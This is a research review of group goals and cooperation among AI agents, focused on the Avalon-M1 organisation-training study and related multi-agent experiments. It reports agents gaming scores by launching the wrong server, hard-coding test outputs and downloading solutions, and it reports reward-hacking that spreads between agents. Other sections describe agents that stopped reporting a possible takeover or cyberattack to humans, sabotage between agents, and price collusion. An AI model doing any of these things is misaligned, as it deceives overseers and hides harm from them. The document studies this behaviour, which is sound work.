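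An agent that behaves as in the last column may have only an assigned group goal if its reward includes what its partner earns. If the reward is purely individual, retraining shows whether the behaviour recurs.

The condition that the agent can adapt is hard to meet. Further training on an individual reward will tend to remove any willingness to clean when this lowers the agent's own reward, while an agent with fixed weights may keep cleaning only because it has never encountered a river that spoils apples. One solution is to vary the effects on the partner throughout training and make them visible, while rewarding the agent only for its own results. The agent would then have no reason to respond to its partner's losses, so a consistent response would be good evidence that it had adopted a group goal.

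Language models can adapt to a new rule without further training, because a researcher can describe it in the prompt. In Riedl's game, for example, a researcher could offer an agent a private bonus for guessing above 40, even when this makes the group miss its target. However, the researcher would first have to remove the instruction to help the group. Otherwise, an agent that turned down the bonus might only be following instructions.

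## Language-model organisations trained on a collective reward

The ten agents in Riedl's guessing game received their group goal as an instruction, and their weights never changed. In *Avalon-M1*, published by the AI company General Reasoning in November 2026, Zarov, Course and colleagues trained a model's weights by rewarding whole organisations of language-model agents for their joint results. They also tested the trained model in games that offered no such reward, which gives some evidence of whether it had learned a general goal of benefiting its group.

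### One company, one reward

Every organisation begins with one agent, the CEO, which reads the task and plans whom to hire. It can hire up to eight specialists, giving each a title such as "Data Engineer" and a job description, and can fire them at any time. The agents all work at the same time, share files and a message board, and can read everything the others have written or received. Their tasks come from 147 training environments and include rebuilding software in a different programming language, betting on sports and writing research reports.

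All of Avalon's agents run the same 120-billion-parameter model, so a specialist differs from the others only in what it has read and written so far, starting with its job description. The Cleanup agents in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* needed separate adapters to split into cleaners and eaters. Avalon's agents don't need them because the CEO gives each copy of the model a different task.

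During training, 16 organisations attempt each task. An organisation's return is the sum of the rewards its agents earn. Apart from small penalties for faulty tool calls, every token an organisation's agents write gets the same learning signal. As in the training of the seven Cleanup models, this signal is the number of standard deviations by which the return lies above or below the average, which here is taken over the 16 organisations. Suppose one organisation solves the task and the other 15 fail equally badly. Every token from the successful organisation then gets a signal of +3.87, including those of a specialist that introduced a bug its colleagues had to fix. Every token from the other 15 gets −0.26, however good the individual contribution was. The method does not attempt credit assignment and relies on such errors averaging out. Each update used 200 groups of organisations early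 in training and up to 900 later.

Other developers treat the members of a team differently. In *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), one model plays every role, but the agents that search for information learn from a teacher model while the leader learns from team rewards. *TeamGym* (2026) includes a test in which a coordinator and the other participants have separate networks and receive the same payoff. According to Zarov and colleagues, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) added a collaboration bonus to the team's reward. Avalon's agents get no such bonus, so helping a colleague earns reward only if it improves the organisation's result.

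The reward also includes a penalty that does not come from the task. This penalty grows with each specialist the CEO could have hired within its budget but did not. Large organisations in training are therefore no evidence that the CEO learned that having many specialists is useful.

### A deadline that rewards parallel work

A collective reward gives agents no reason to work in parallel if one agent working alone can reach the same result more slowly. Zarov and colleagues therefore stop each organisation after a set time and count only the reward it has earned by then.

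Suppose a program must pass 60 tests, and one agent can get 10 of them passing per hour. With a two-hour deadline, an agent working alone gets 20 passing. A CEO and two specialists might spend half an hour planning, then each work on separate tests at the same speed and get 45 passing. Without the deadline, the lone agent and the team would both eventually get all 60 passing and earn the same reward.

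This works only for tasks where partial progress counts, measured for example by the share of tests passed or the value of a portfolio. The time limit rose from two hours to just over five during training, and in a typical step 35 to 50 per cent of runs reached it. An organisation gets nothing extra for finishing early, so the limit rewards speed only when time is short.

### Lead engineers, reviewers and offers of help

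Over the 200 training steps, the CEO changed how it built organisations. In 15 environments where agents write a large program from scratch, Lead Engineers made up about 1 per cent of hires for the first 80 steps and 11 per cent by the end. In early organisations, every specialist reported directly to the CEO. In a later one, which built a football-management game, a Lead Developer wrote the first version and several other specialists extended it.

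The leads spent 6.5 per cent of their tool calls on coordination, compared with 31 per cent for other specialists, and did twice as much of the building. Their colleagues read the lead's record 15 times as often as one another's, and the CEO inspected it 25 times as often as the others' records. Opening plans also shifted towards having a single builder. The share that gave each agent its own component of the program fell from 71 to 36 per cent, while the share in which one agent builds and others test and review rose from 22 to 49 per cent. Zarov and colleagues compare this with the "surgical team" in Frederick Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, where one programmer does the central work and the rest support it.

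A hierarchy can also save time on communication. If each link between two agents takes up a fraction c of their time, the average share of time that n agents spend coordinating is

c(n − 1) if everyone talks to everyone

2c(n − 1)/n if communication follows a tree

With c = 0.1, nine agents would spend 80 per cent of their time coordinating in the first case and about 18 per cent in the second. The measured share rose from 12 per cent with a budget of one specialist to 30 per cent with eight, which the tree formula fits much better. But the organisations weren't pure trees, because specialists in larger ones mostly coordinated with one another rather than through the CEO.

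Agents also began to check one another's work more often, and the share of runs with at least one peer review rose from 40 to 67 per cent. In one mathematics task, a proof relied on the claim that however the numbers 1 to 5 are coloured red or blue, two different numbers of the same colour will add up to another number of that colour. A critic refuted this by colouring 1, 2 and 4 red and 3 and 5 blue. The organisation then submitted a different proof and got full marks. Some reviews were wrong. In one chemistry task, an analyst "corrected" an accurate reading of a molecule.

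Runs also grew longer, from 1.3 to 2.5 hours on average, which gave agents more chances to review something at least once. If they had reviewed at a constant rate, the extra length alone would have raised the share from 40 to about 63 per cent. The tokens agents spent on writing and reading reviews rose from 900 to 2,900 per hour, which is stronger evidence than the change in the share.

Longer runs explain much less of the rise in offers of help. In organisations with at least two specialists, the share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10 per cent towards 60 per cent. If specialists had kept making plans and offers at the same rate, the longer runs would have raised that share to only about 18 per cent. In a betting task, for example, a specialist looked for the prediction model in the shared files, found none, and asked the colleague building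 it about progress and offered to help. The measure counts plans and offers, so we cannot tell how often help followed or whether it was useful.

The reward counts a colleague's progress as much as the helper's own, so helping increases the helper's reward. These offers are therefore not evidence that the agents have adopted a group goal.

### What the organisation adds at equal computation

Training raised Avalon's average score across 16 benchmarks and different organisation sizes from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. After training, an organisation of up to eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and led by an average of 3.6 points across all of them. The same set-up lowered the average score of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has the same base model, by 2.7 points. Avalon's training therefore seems to have taught it to work in an organisation, although Nemotron may just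 have struggled with unfamiliar tools.

An organisation also writes far more text than a single agent. To see how much the extra text matters, Zarov and colleagues made one agent keep working until it had produced as many tokens as the organisation. They also had eight agents attempt each task separately and another copy of the model pick the best answer.

| Score, per cent | One agent | Organisation | One agent, equal tokens | Eight separate agents |
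|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 14 benchmarks with all four methods | 52.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| Mathematical proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Web search (BrowseComp) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

On the benchmarks where the organisation beat a single agent, extra tokens alone account for about four fifths of its gain. Its average lead over both alternatives is less than a point. Organisations did best on professional work, which agents can divide and then combine. Separate attempts did better at web search, where one success is enough if the model can recognise it. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found similar variation when it compared ten teams of ten DeepSeek agents with about 100 independent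 agents. Teams did better on three of eight tasks and tied on three. Independent agents did better on one task, and on another at all but the largest budget.

The clearer advantage is speed. An Avalon organisation finished about three times as fast as the single agent with equal tokens and nearly twice as fast as the separate agents. It took 48 minutes on average to complete a mathematical proof, compared with 132 for the single agent. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from fixed processing speeds to remove the effect of a busy computer cluster. The training also rewarded speed under a deadline.

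Even with more time, the organisations did not gain a large lead over the single agent. On research and engineering problems lasting up to 12 hours, those with two or four specialists overtook it after about 0.4 hours but finished only 0.7 and 1.3 points ahead, respectively. Those with eight specialists finished slightly behind it.

### Pursuing the score

Training reinforced high scores, which did not always match the results the designers wanted. When the task was to write a Redis database server in Rust, one submitted program merely started a server written in Python. In another environment, an agent asked to write a C compiler built a table of the correct outputs for the public test programs. It scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. General Reasoning eventually made 305 software fixes across 114 environments to close such loopholes and repair other faults.

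The agents' behaviour after the fixes is more informative about their goal because it shows how they adapted when their actions had different effects, as in the test of Kenton and colleagues. In one environment, agents could find the official solutions in the history of the code they were repairing. After General Reasoning removed that history, agents in 24 of 66 runs downloaded the solutions from the internet. Those runs scored 0.58 on average, and the others 0.05. The switch to another source of solutions suggests that the agents were pursuing the score, but some of this adaptation may have come from further training and not from agents reacting during a run.

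### Games without a collective reward

Zarov and colleagues also tested ten versions of the model, saved between training steps 50 and 200, in games it had not trained on. These games can set an agent's own payoff against the group's, which the collective reward never did. However, the agents only read about these payoffs in their prompts and were not trained on them, because the weights stayed fixed during the games.

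In a public-goods game, each agent decides how much of its money to put into a common pool, which grows and benefits everyone. Suppose the pool is doubled and split equally among eight agents. Each token given brings the group two tokens but returns only a quarter of a token to the giver. Avalon's agents gave 49 per cent of their money at step 50, 81 per cent at step 100, 31 per cent at step 150 and 51 per cent at step 200.

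In the last round, an agent that wants the group to do well has as much reason to give as before, but an agent that gives only to keep others giving has none. At step 100, no agent gave anything in the last round in 23 per cent of runs. From step 150 on, this happened in 71 per cent. When agents could punish one another, they gave 94 to 97 per cent throughout training.

In the stag hunt, each of eight agents can hunt a hare for a guaranteed 4 tokens or join a stag hunt, which yields more but fails unless at least six take part. Over training, the share of agents that chose the stag fell from 98 to 56 per cent, and the average number of successful stag hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. In their written reasoning, agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed tokens more often, but they did not mention self-interest more often.

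This need not mean they cared less about the group. If too few others join, an agent that hunts the stag gains nothing for anyone and gives up the 4 tokens it could have added to the group's total. Even agents that care only about the total should hunt hares if they doubt that enough others will join, just as each of the two agents at the log should leave it alone if it expects the other to.

Some of the caution may also have come from another part of the training. For environments about building wealth, Zarov and colleagues used an objective close to maximising the average logarithm of wealth, because they wanted agents to avoid ruin. An agent maximising this average would refuse, for example, a bet that triples its money half the time and otherwise leaves it with a fifth. The bet increases wealth by 60 per cent on average, but one win and one loss together leave only 60 per cent of the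 original money. A model that learned to refuse such bets might also prefer the hare, whatever it had learned about groups. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

Another game divided eight agents into two teams. At step 50, agents spent 56 per cent of their tokens on harming the other team. This fell to about 2 per cent around step 150, then rose to 10 to 12 per cent near the end. Agents mostly kept the tokens they saved or gave them to their own team. A pool that benefited all eight agents never received more than 1 per cent, although agents with a general regard for groups should have found it attractive. In a fishing game, agents took close to the sustainable amount at every stage of training, but they were told what that amount was and only had to follow it.

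The game that comes closest to testing for an adopted group goal has a crew of eight who will run out of air unless two members leave and die. Some agents left at every stage of training. At first too many did, causing 0.73 unnecessary deaths per run at step 50, compared with 0.20 at step 200. But in 2 of 30 runs at step 200, most of the agents drawn by lot refused to go, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out. One of those drawn had written, "Happy to go if the group thinks I should," and then stayed. Some agents were already willing to die for the crew at step 50, and the model may have learned this from stories in the text it was pretrained on, so we cannot attribute it to the collective reward.

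### Refusing to do harm but not reporting it

In three further scenarios, agents could do something harmful and also report the problem to humans. The scenarios are based on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents coordinated over an improvised message board and none alerted a human.

| Scenario | Harmful act | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can take control from a human committee | none did it | 100% of runs | at most 7% of runs from step 100 |
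| Engineers must sign a falsified safety report | at least 99% refused | 68% of engineers | fell to 36–38%, then 53% at step 200 |
| Other agents press them to join a cyberattack | none joined | 77% of runs | 0–3% of runs from step 150 |

In the cyberattack scenario, agents continued to notice the problems long after they had almost stopped reporting them. At least one agent considered alerting the humans in 97 to 100 per cent of runs until step 180, and in 70 per cent at step 200. Zarov and colleagues call this pattern insularity and suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the organisation.

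They interpret the results overall as showing that cooperation became more conditional. It held up where agents could enforce it or where it brought a benefit within the task, and weakened where it depended on trust or brought no such benefit. The effect of punishment, the empty pools in the last round and the decline in reporting fit this interpretation well, but the recovery in reporting by the engineers does not. The crew that needed volunteers to die is also hard to reconcile with it, because that crew did better until step 190 even though the volunteers gained nothing.

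The agents grew more reluctant to harm a rival team, which suggests a simpler account in which training weakened any tendency, kind or cruel, that earned no reward in the task. On either account, the agents did not develop a general regard for groups. They learned to work for the organisation's score, and when that score was not at stake, they helped a group in only some situations.

### How much the collective reward explains

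It is hard to tell which of these changes the collective reward caused. Zarov and colleagues had no computing power left to train the same model as a single agent on the same tasks for the same length of time. That training might also have made the model more cautious and less inclined to report wrongdoing. They note that in earlier research, single agents also reported wrongdoing less often when tasks were more complex. The benchmark scores are also hard to interpret without this comparison, because organisations produced about 90 per cent of the training tokens and the model therefore had much less practice at working alone.

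The designers also built in part of the structure. Every organisation starts with a CEO, and specialists have a special tool for reporting to it, so training can add layers to the hierarchy but did not create it. The model would have known about lead engineers and code reviews from its pretraining, and then learned from 38,374 examples produced by another language model, GLM-5.2. These influences explain why it could hire a Lead Engineer, but not why it hired so few for 80 steps and many more later, so the reward probably played a part. However, untrained models can also form tiers within a single task, and nobody has shown that the leads improved Avalon's results. A researcher could test whether they did by forbidding the CEO to appoint them and comparing the scores.

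All the findings come from one training run, so we don't know whether a second run would produce the same organisation. The run also used several orders of magnitude less reinforcement learning than the leading companies use. Giving in the public-goods game fell by 50 percentage points between steps 100 and 150 and then rose by 20, so longer training might leave it at a different level from the one at step 200.

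*s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) avoided two of these problems by training teams without a chief or roles and comparing them with single agents that had a matching training budget. In one task, each agent knew one number and at least one member had to list them all. Teams twice as large as those in training solved over 25 times as many of these problems as the best alternative. In a maze that any agent could solve alone, teams outperformed independent agents by at most 9.4 percentage points. Learning to communicate for a team reward helped most where no agent could succeed without the others. These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and neither task resembles building a large program, so it remains open whether a model of Avalon's size would appoint a leader if it were not given a CEO.

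## Language-model groups with no assigned group goal

Zarov and colleagues changed Avalon-M1's weights by rewarding whole organisations. Agents with fixed weights can also change one another's behaviour, because what one agent writes can become part of another's prompt. The agents in Riedl's guessing game had fixed weights, but they also had instructions to help the group. Other researchers have left out such instructions, or report having done so.

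### Agreeing on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied agents whose prompts did not mention that they belonged to a group. The program repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random, and each names one of ten letters. If the letters match, both agents' scores rise; otherwise, both fall by the same amount. Each agent's prompt lists its last five games, and its weights never change.

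Populations of all four models tested ended up using a single letter. All but the oldest model, Llama 2, did so by the 15th round of play across the population, and groups of 200 took about as long as groups of 24.

The population can reach a consensus without any agent having it as a goal. Suppose 13 agents use M and 11 use Q. A Q user matches 10 of its 23 possible partners and would match 13 if it switched to M. An M user matches 12 and would match only 11 if it switched. Each switch to M increases the advantage of switching for the remaining Q users, until everyone uses M. The number of matching pairs is a potential for this game, so agents that improve their own scores also increase a shared function, as the cleaner and the eater did. The scoring gives each pair a common aim for one game, and the population's consensus is a side effect.

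The populations also favoured some letters over others, even when the agents had shown no preference in their first game. With two letters, M and Q, agents almost always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that had not. By the third game, their reactions favoured M. After one history of two failed games, agents chose M 85 per cent of the time, but after the same history with the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. An observer of many populations might therefore attribute to the group a preference that no member had at the start. The preference comes from how each copy of the model reacts to its history, which its first move doesn't reveal.

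Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. Once there were enough of them, the whole population switched, although it took a larger minority to overturn a favoured letter. This suggests that the agents used the letter only to match their partners, since agents attached to the letter itself would have kept it.

### Eighteen villagers

Unlike agreeing on a shared letter, dividing labour requires agents to behave differently from one another. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that a division of labour emerges in a simulated village built to test a theory of rural society by the sociologist Fei Xiaotong. The village has two families of six agents each, plus six agents without relatives. All 18 run the same model with fixed weights. In each of 30 rounds, the agents form communities, discuss the work and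 decide how to split their time among three goods. Time spent on a good raises an agent's skill at making it.

The evidence is a "lock-in" score, which reached 0.972 when all agents started with equal skills and 0.985 when each group started with its own speciality. The study defines the score in two ways. One definition compares the shares of time ℓ that an agent spends on the goods with its skills s:

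lock-in = ℓ · s / (|ℓ| |s|)

The score is 1 when the two have the same proportions. The other definition uses the agent's preferences for the goods in place of ℓ.

An agent can score high on the time-based definition without specialising. Suppose an agent starts with a skill of 2 in everything and always spends 50, 30 and 20 per cent of its time on the three goods. After 30 rounds its skills are 17, 11 and 8, and its score has risen from 0.94 to 0.998, although it has not changed how it divides its time. An agent that splits its time equally scores 1 from the start. Eighteen identical generalists could all get the top score, because the measure does not compare agents. The preference-based score has the same flaw, since an agent that wants all goods equally and is equally good at making them also scores 1.

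When Ji and colleagues removed the parts of the program that handle emotion, moral judgement and social identity, lock-in stayed just as high. They conclude that stable specialisation largely comes from the language model itself, but it could also come from practice reinforcing any habit.

The village also has something close to a team reward. Members of a community pool their goods and share them out by preference. If Y(r) is the amount of good r in the pool, p_i(r) is agent i's preference for it and P(r) is the sum of all members' preferences, the agent receives p_i(r)Y(r)/P(r). Its score is the smallest ratio, over the three goods, of what it receives to how much it wants:

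u_i = min over r of Y(r)/P(r)

The agent's own preference cancels out, so every member of the community gets the same score, apart from the effect of goods left over from earlier rounds. The prompt also mentions a desire to achieve "personal and community goals". Each community's agents therefore have an assigned group goal, even though no reward updates their weights.

### A few cooperative agents among many

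In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents with changed weights can influence others whose weights stay fixed. Two teams of five agents play ten rounds in which each team cooperates or defects. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the rounds count for more. Before each choice, the members of a team argue in turn and then vote.

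The researchers trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on persuasive arguments for cooperation written by a larger model. With this "seed" among four untrained teammates, cooperation rose from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent. The seed's own vote accounts for part of the rise, but its teammates also switched positions, 61 times towards cooperation and 28 times away from it.

Hsing and colleagues attribute the seed's influence to its arguments, because cooperation fell to 38 per cent when the seed could announce its vote but not give reasons. With four silenced seeds, however, the rate was still only 50 per cent. Four votes out of five are enough to decide every round, so either the silenced seeds did not always vote to cooperate or the figure also counts another team's choices. Silencing the seeds may have changed more than their ability to persuade.

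After three seeds had brought a team to full cooperation, the researchers replaced them with untrained agents, and the cooperation rate fell only to 82.5 per cent. The remaining agents could still see the results of earlier rounds, so they may have expected cooperation to keep benefiting them. Hsing and colleagues say that a fresh game would be needed to distinguish this expectation from a lasting change in the agents. A seed trained to argue for defection had the opposite effect, lowering cooperation among untrained agents from 62 to 13 per cent.

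The study tested agents in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents need both sugar and spice and must trade to survive. All the agents had the same prompt telling them to exploit others. Trades succeeded 91.5 per cent of the time in a population of 100 trained agents and 21.6 per cent of the time in a population of 100 untrained ones. This comparison shows that training carried over to a new world, but it does not show that a few cooperative agents changed the rest.

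To test for spreading, the researchers mixed trained agents, which also started with altruistic beliefs, into a population of untrained, neutral ones.

| Share of trained agents | Successful trades, trained with untrained | Successful trades, untrained with untrained | Untrained with untrained, steps 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 34.8% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 82.9% | 34.5% | 9.7% |
| 40% | 78.4% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
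| 50% | 76.1% | 38.2% | 55.3% |

Untrained agents traded well with trained partners, but their success with one another hardly improved until late in the game. This late rise was clearest when half the population was trained, and it may partly reflect which agents had survived, since many starve during the game. A seed that addresses its whole team at once seems to have far more influence than one that meets others in pairs.

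### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up behaviour that their instructions forbid. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer. An agent could honestly fail this test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code designed only to pass it. All the models had fixed weights, and most experiments used a single OpenAI model.

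Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent cheated if the record showed a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", compared with 4 per cent if it showed only honest work.

The agents did not need a group to behave this way, although the behavior looks like loyalty to the group's ways. When the record presented the cheat as an agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when the same cheat came from a teammate. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated without an example to copy, after reading one sentence that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. An agent with the goal of getting its own work accepted would behave this way. The record shows what gets accepted and includes a method that works.

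Some agents also cheated without approval. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one in the record still cheated. Honest agents could also spread their view. When the record carried no labels, a warning in the team chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. When the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

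The habit of cheating carried over with the text, because only the text had changed. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty record. New agents given only the first agent's notes cheated 39 per cent of the time. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. However, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

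The weights still matter because they determine how a model responds to what it reads. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### A common task without a structure

In other experiments, agents receive a common task and have to organise themselves, so the group goal is assigned and only the group's structure can emerge. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that shared a forum for coordination and received identical instructions to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working independently, but they used about four times as much text and could search more of the code. In the parts of the code that both groups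 searched, the two groups found about as many flaws for the same amount of text.

Designers can also write the roles into the prompts. When Anthropic had teams build a computer game in the same research, it made little difference whether the prompt prescribed roles, appointed a chief executive or just told agents to form teams. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) tested written roles more closely with three copies of one model, which acted as planner, executor and reviewer. Without role instructions, all three worked out their own final answer in at least 84 per cent of first attempts, compared with at most 12 per cent with roles.

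The roles made the agents specialise, but they did not improve the team's first answer. On mathematics problems, two of the three models did equally well with or without roles, and the third did 5 percentage points better without them. This is less surprising when the same model plays every role, because the planner has no ability that the executor lacks.

Roles mattered more after a wrong answer. With one model, teams without roles corrected 61 per cent of their failures, compared with 22 per cent for teams with roles. In teams with roles, the reviewer often refused to submit an answer, so the team received fewer hints from an evaluator that knew the solution. When Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts but had an answer submitted in every cycle, the correction rate rose from 20 to 61 per cent. Agents can therefore follow their assigned roles and still do worse on the shared task.

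### Many copies of one model

Copies of one model can converge on the same choice without a group goal, and sometimes without exchanging messages. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 independently chose the same name for their code branch. Anthropic attributes such matches to the agents' similar models, prompts and tools. Most of these agents matched from the start, whereas the pairs in the naming game needed practice to agree on a letter.

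Acting alike can also harm the group. In one run, agents sharing a job queue each tried to get their own jobs through. They sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

In a pricing game, three to eight sellers bought at the same wholesale price and were each told to maximise their own profit. When they could message one another privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct messages, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. Selfish sellers have good reason to match high prices. Suppose four sellers buy at 10, charge 15 and share 100 customers, so that each earns 125 per round. A seller that undercuts the others by a penny takes all 100 customers and earns 499 that round, but earns nothing afterwards if the others drop their prices to 10. Matching the others earns more if at least three more rounds follow. High prices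 benefit the sellers as a group, but each seller needs only its own profit goal and a view of the others' prices to help keep them high.

Agents with the same weights can still work against each other when their tasks conflict. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They soon began to sabotage each other's work. Many groups later made a truce after the agents realised that they had received conflicting instructions, and with one model, Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended this way. Communication helped the agents stop fighting, but they did not agree on a programming language, and in many of these runs they asked a human to intervene.

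In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was running separately came to work together on an aim that nobody had set for them as a group. Their cooperation alone does not show that a group goal had formed, because near-identical models with similar tasks and obstacles may each already have a reason to pursue the same aim. A way to communicate is then enough for them to combine their efforts. Some may also join simply because they read messages showing others doing so, as in Vaid's teams.

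A researcher could separate these explanations in a closed simulation by giving some agents tasks that the joint effort does not help. If those agents stay out, the others probably joined to advance their own tasks. If they join, the researcher could change the messages to show everyone else giving up. An agent that was only following the others should then stop, while one that had adopted the group's aim should continue as long as its work could still make a difference.

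## From small simulations to large AI systems

Most of the controlled evidence about shared goals comes from small simulations, but the systems that cause concern, such as the 1,200 agents that joined forces in July 2026, are much larger. Suppose a group of small agents in a grid world settles into stable roles, or even passes a test for an adopted group goal. A researcher who expects the same of large AI systems is assuming that:

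- the incentives produced the behaviour, so it would return if training started again
- the agents would behave the same way with partners they had not trained with
- the behaviour would survive as the agents became more capable and their groups grew
- large systems face similar incentives and respond to them in similar ways

### Why small worlds might be a guide

An incentive does not depend on how an agent is built. If a lone cleaner loses a point by cleaning, that is true for both a tiny network and a trillion-parameter language model. Either one should stop cleaning if it learns to increase its own reward.

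Experiments in small worlds are also easier to control and repeat. A researcher can retrain two agents at the river hundreds of times and change one payoff at a time, whereas General Reasoning trained Avalon-M1 once and could not afford a single-agent comparison. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, experiments with many copies of a state-of-the-art model are very expensive, and test worlds realistic enough for the lessons to transfer are difficult to build. That report therefore recommends preliminary studies with smaller groups or less advanced agents, alongside better theory.

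### Which outcome training finds

The same incentives can permit several outcomes, and which one occurs may depend on chance. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Robots that train together learn to swerve to the same side, but that side varies randomly between training runs, so robots from different runs crash half the time. After seeing one run, we can expect the robots in the next run to agree on a side, but we can't predict which side they will choose.

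Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how badly such arbitrary agreements can fail. In their simplest game, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained by self-play, where one learning program controls both players, settle on one of the 1-point levers. Two agents from different runs match about one time in nine, so they average 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, but self-play avoids it because partners that train together can agree on a 1-point lever.

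Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game during training. An agent maximises

J_OP = E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

Here J is the team's expected return, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. Because the agent can no longer rely on its partner to pick the same 1-point lever, it learns to choose the 0.9-point lever.

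They also tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can give each other a limited number of hints. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds, and had every pair play 10,000 games.

| Training | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
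|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with the prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents had learned private codes. One agent named a colour to tell its partner to discard a card, but an agent from another run took this as a signal to play a different card. All these agents were assigned the same group goal, so their low scores when paired across runs are not evidence of conflicting goals. A score of 24 with a familiar partner is also not evidence of a general ability to cooperate.

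Network size also affected coordination. When trained with other-play, agents with the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly with agents from other runs, but agents with more complex networks developed different strategies and scored lower when paired with one another. The networks differed by only a layer or a shortcut connection. A researcher who tested only the simplest design might have concluded that the game leads every agent to the same strategy.

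Even agreement across training runs may not extend to other kinds of partner. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board-game club to play with two of the agents. The self-play agent scored an average of 20.99 with agents that differed only in random seed, but 9.15 with people. The other-play agent averaged 15.75 with them. The players were not experts, which may explain part of the drop for both agents.

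### Meeting strangers with different interests

Hanabi players share one reward, whereas large AI systems will also meet agents whose interests differ from theirs. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built 21 worlds and about 85 tests to study how agents handle such encounters. A group trains in one world, such as Cleanup or Commons Harvest. The researchers then place some of its agents in the same world with unfamiliar ones and score them without further training. In some tests the trained agents are the majority and must cope with a few strangers, while in others they are a minority and must fit in with, for example, agents that clean only if others clean.

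The researchers trained agents with three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version in which the agents shared their rewards. Overall, the prosocial agents earned less with strangers than the selfish ones did, but the result varied by game. In a stag hunt, two kinds of prosocial agent did about as well as their selfish counterparts during training but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had practised only with cooperators, so strangers could exploit them. In Cleanup, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

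Roles can also depend on the group they developed in. In a world where agents keep two chemical cycles running, one algorithm produced groups that did well in training and in the other tests. These groups did badly when copies of one member filled every place, because some members had learned specialities that relied on others. Leibo and colleagues conclude that a fixed division of labour can be efficient but makes a group less robust.

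Melting Pot is designed to penalise such specialists by drawing each agent independently. If three of a group's seven members clean and four eat, and a test draws teams of three with replacement, (4/7)³ or about 19 per cent of the teams will have no cleaner. A low score may therefore mean that the roles were useful, but only within a particular group. To do well, agents have to choose their roles after seeing what the others do.

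A public contest in 2023 used four Melting Pot worlds, including Cleanup. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 tests the contestants had not seen. Eight teams beat the best earlier method reported in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022). The winning entry followed rules that its programmers had written separately for each world, and it did not learn.

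Many high-scoring entries left the unfamiliar agents with low rewards. In one recorded game, two agents from the same entry eliminated the only unfamiliar agent and then shared the territory. Measuring only how well the two worked together would not have revealed this harm. The contest ranked entries only by the rewards of the submitted agents, and Trivedi and colleagues suggest that future contests should also count the effect on the other agents.

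A later analysis, *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), supports their concern. It used the results to estimate whether each entry had abilities such as reciprocating help and following conventions. Higher-ranked entries tended to do better when a test required none of these abilities, and some lower-ranked entries appeared better at reciprocating and following conventions. The estimates are rough because few tests required some of the abilities, but they are a reason not to treat a high score in a cooperative game as a sign of a cooperative disposition.

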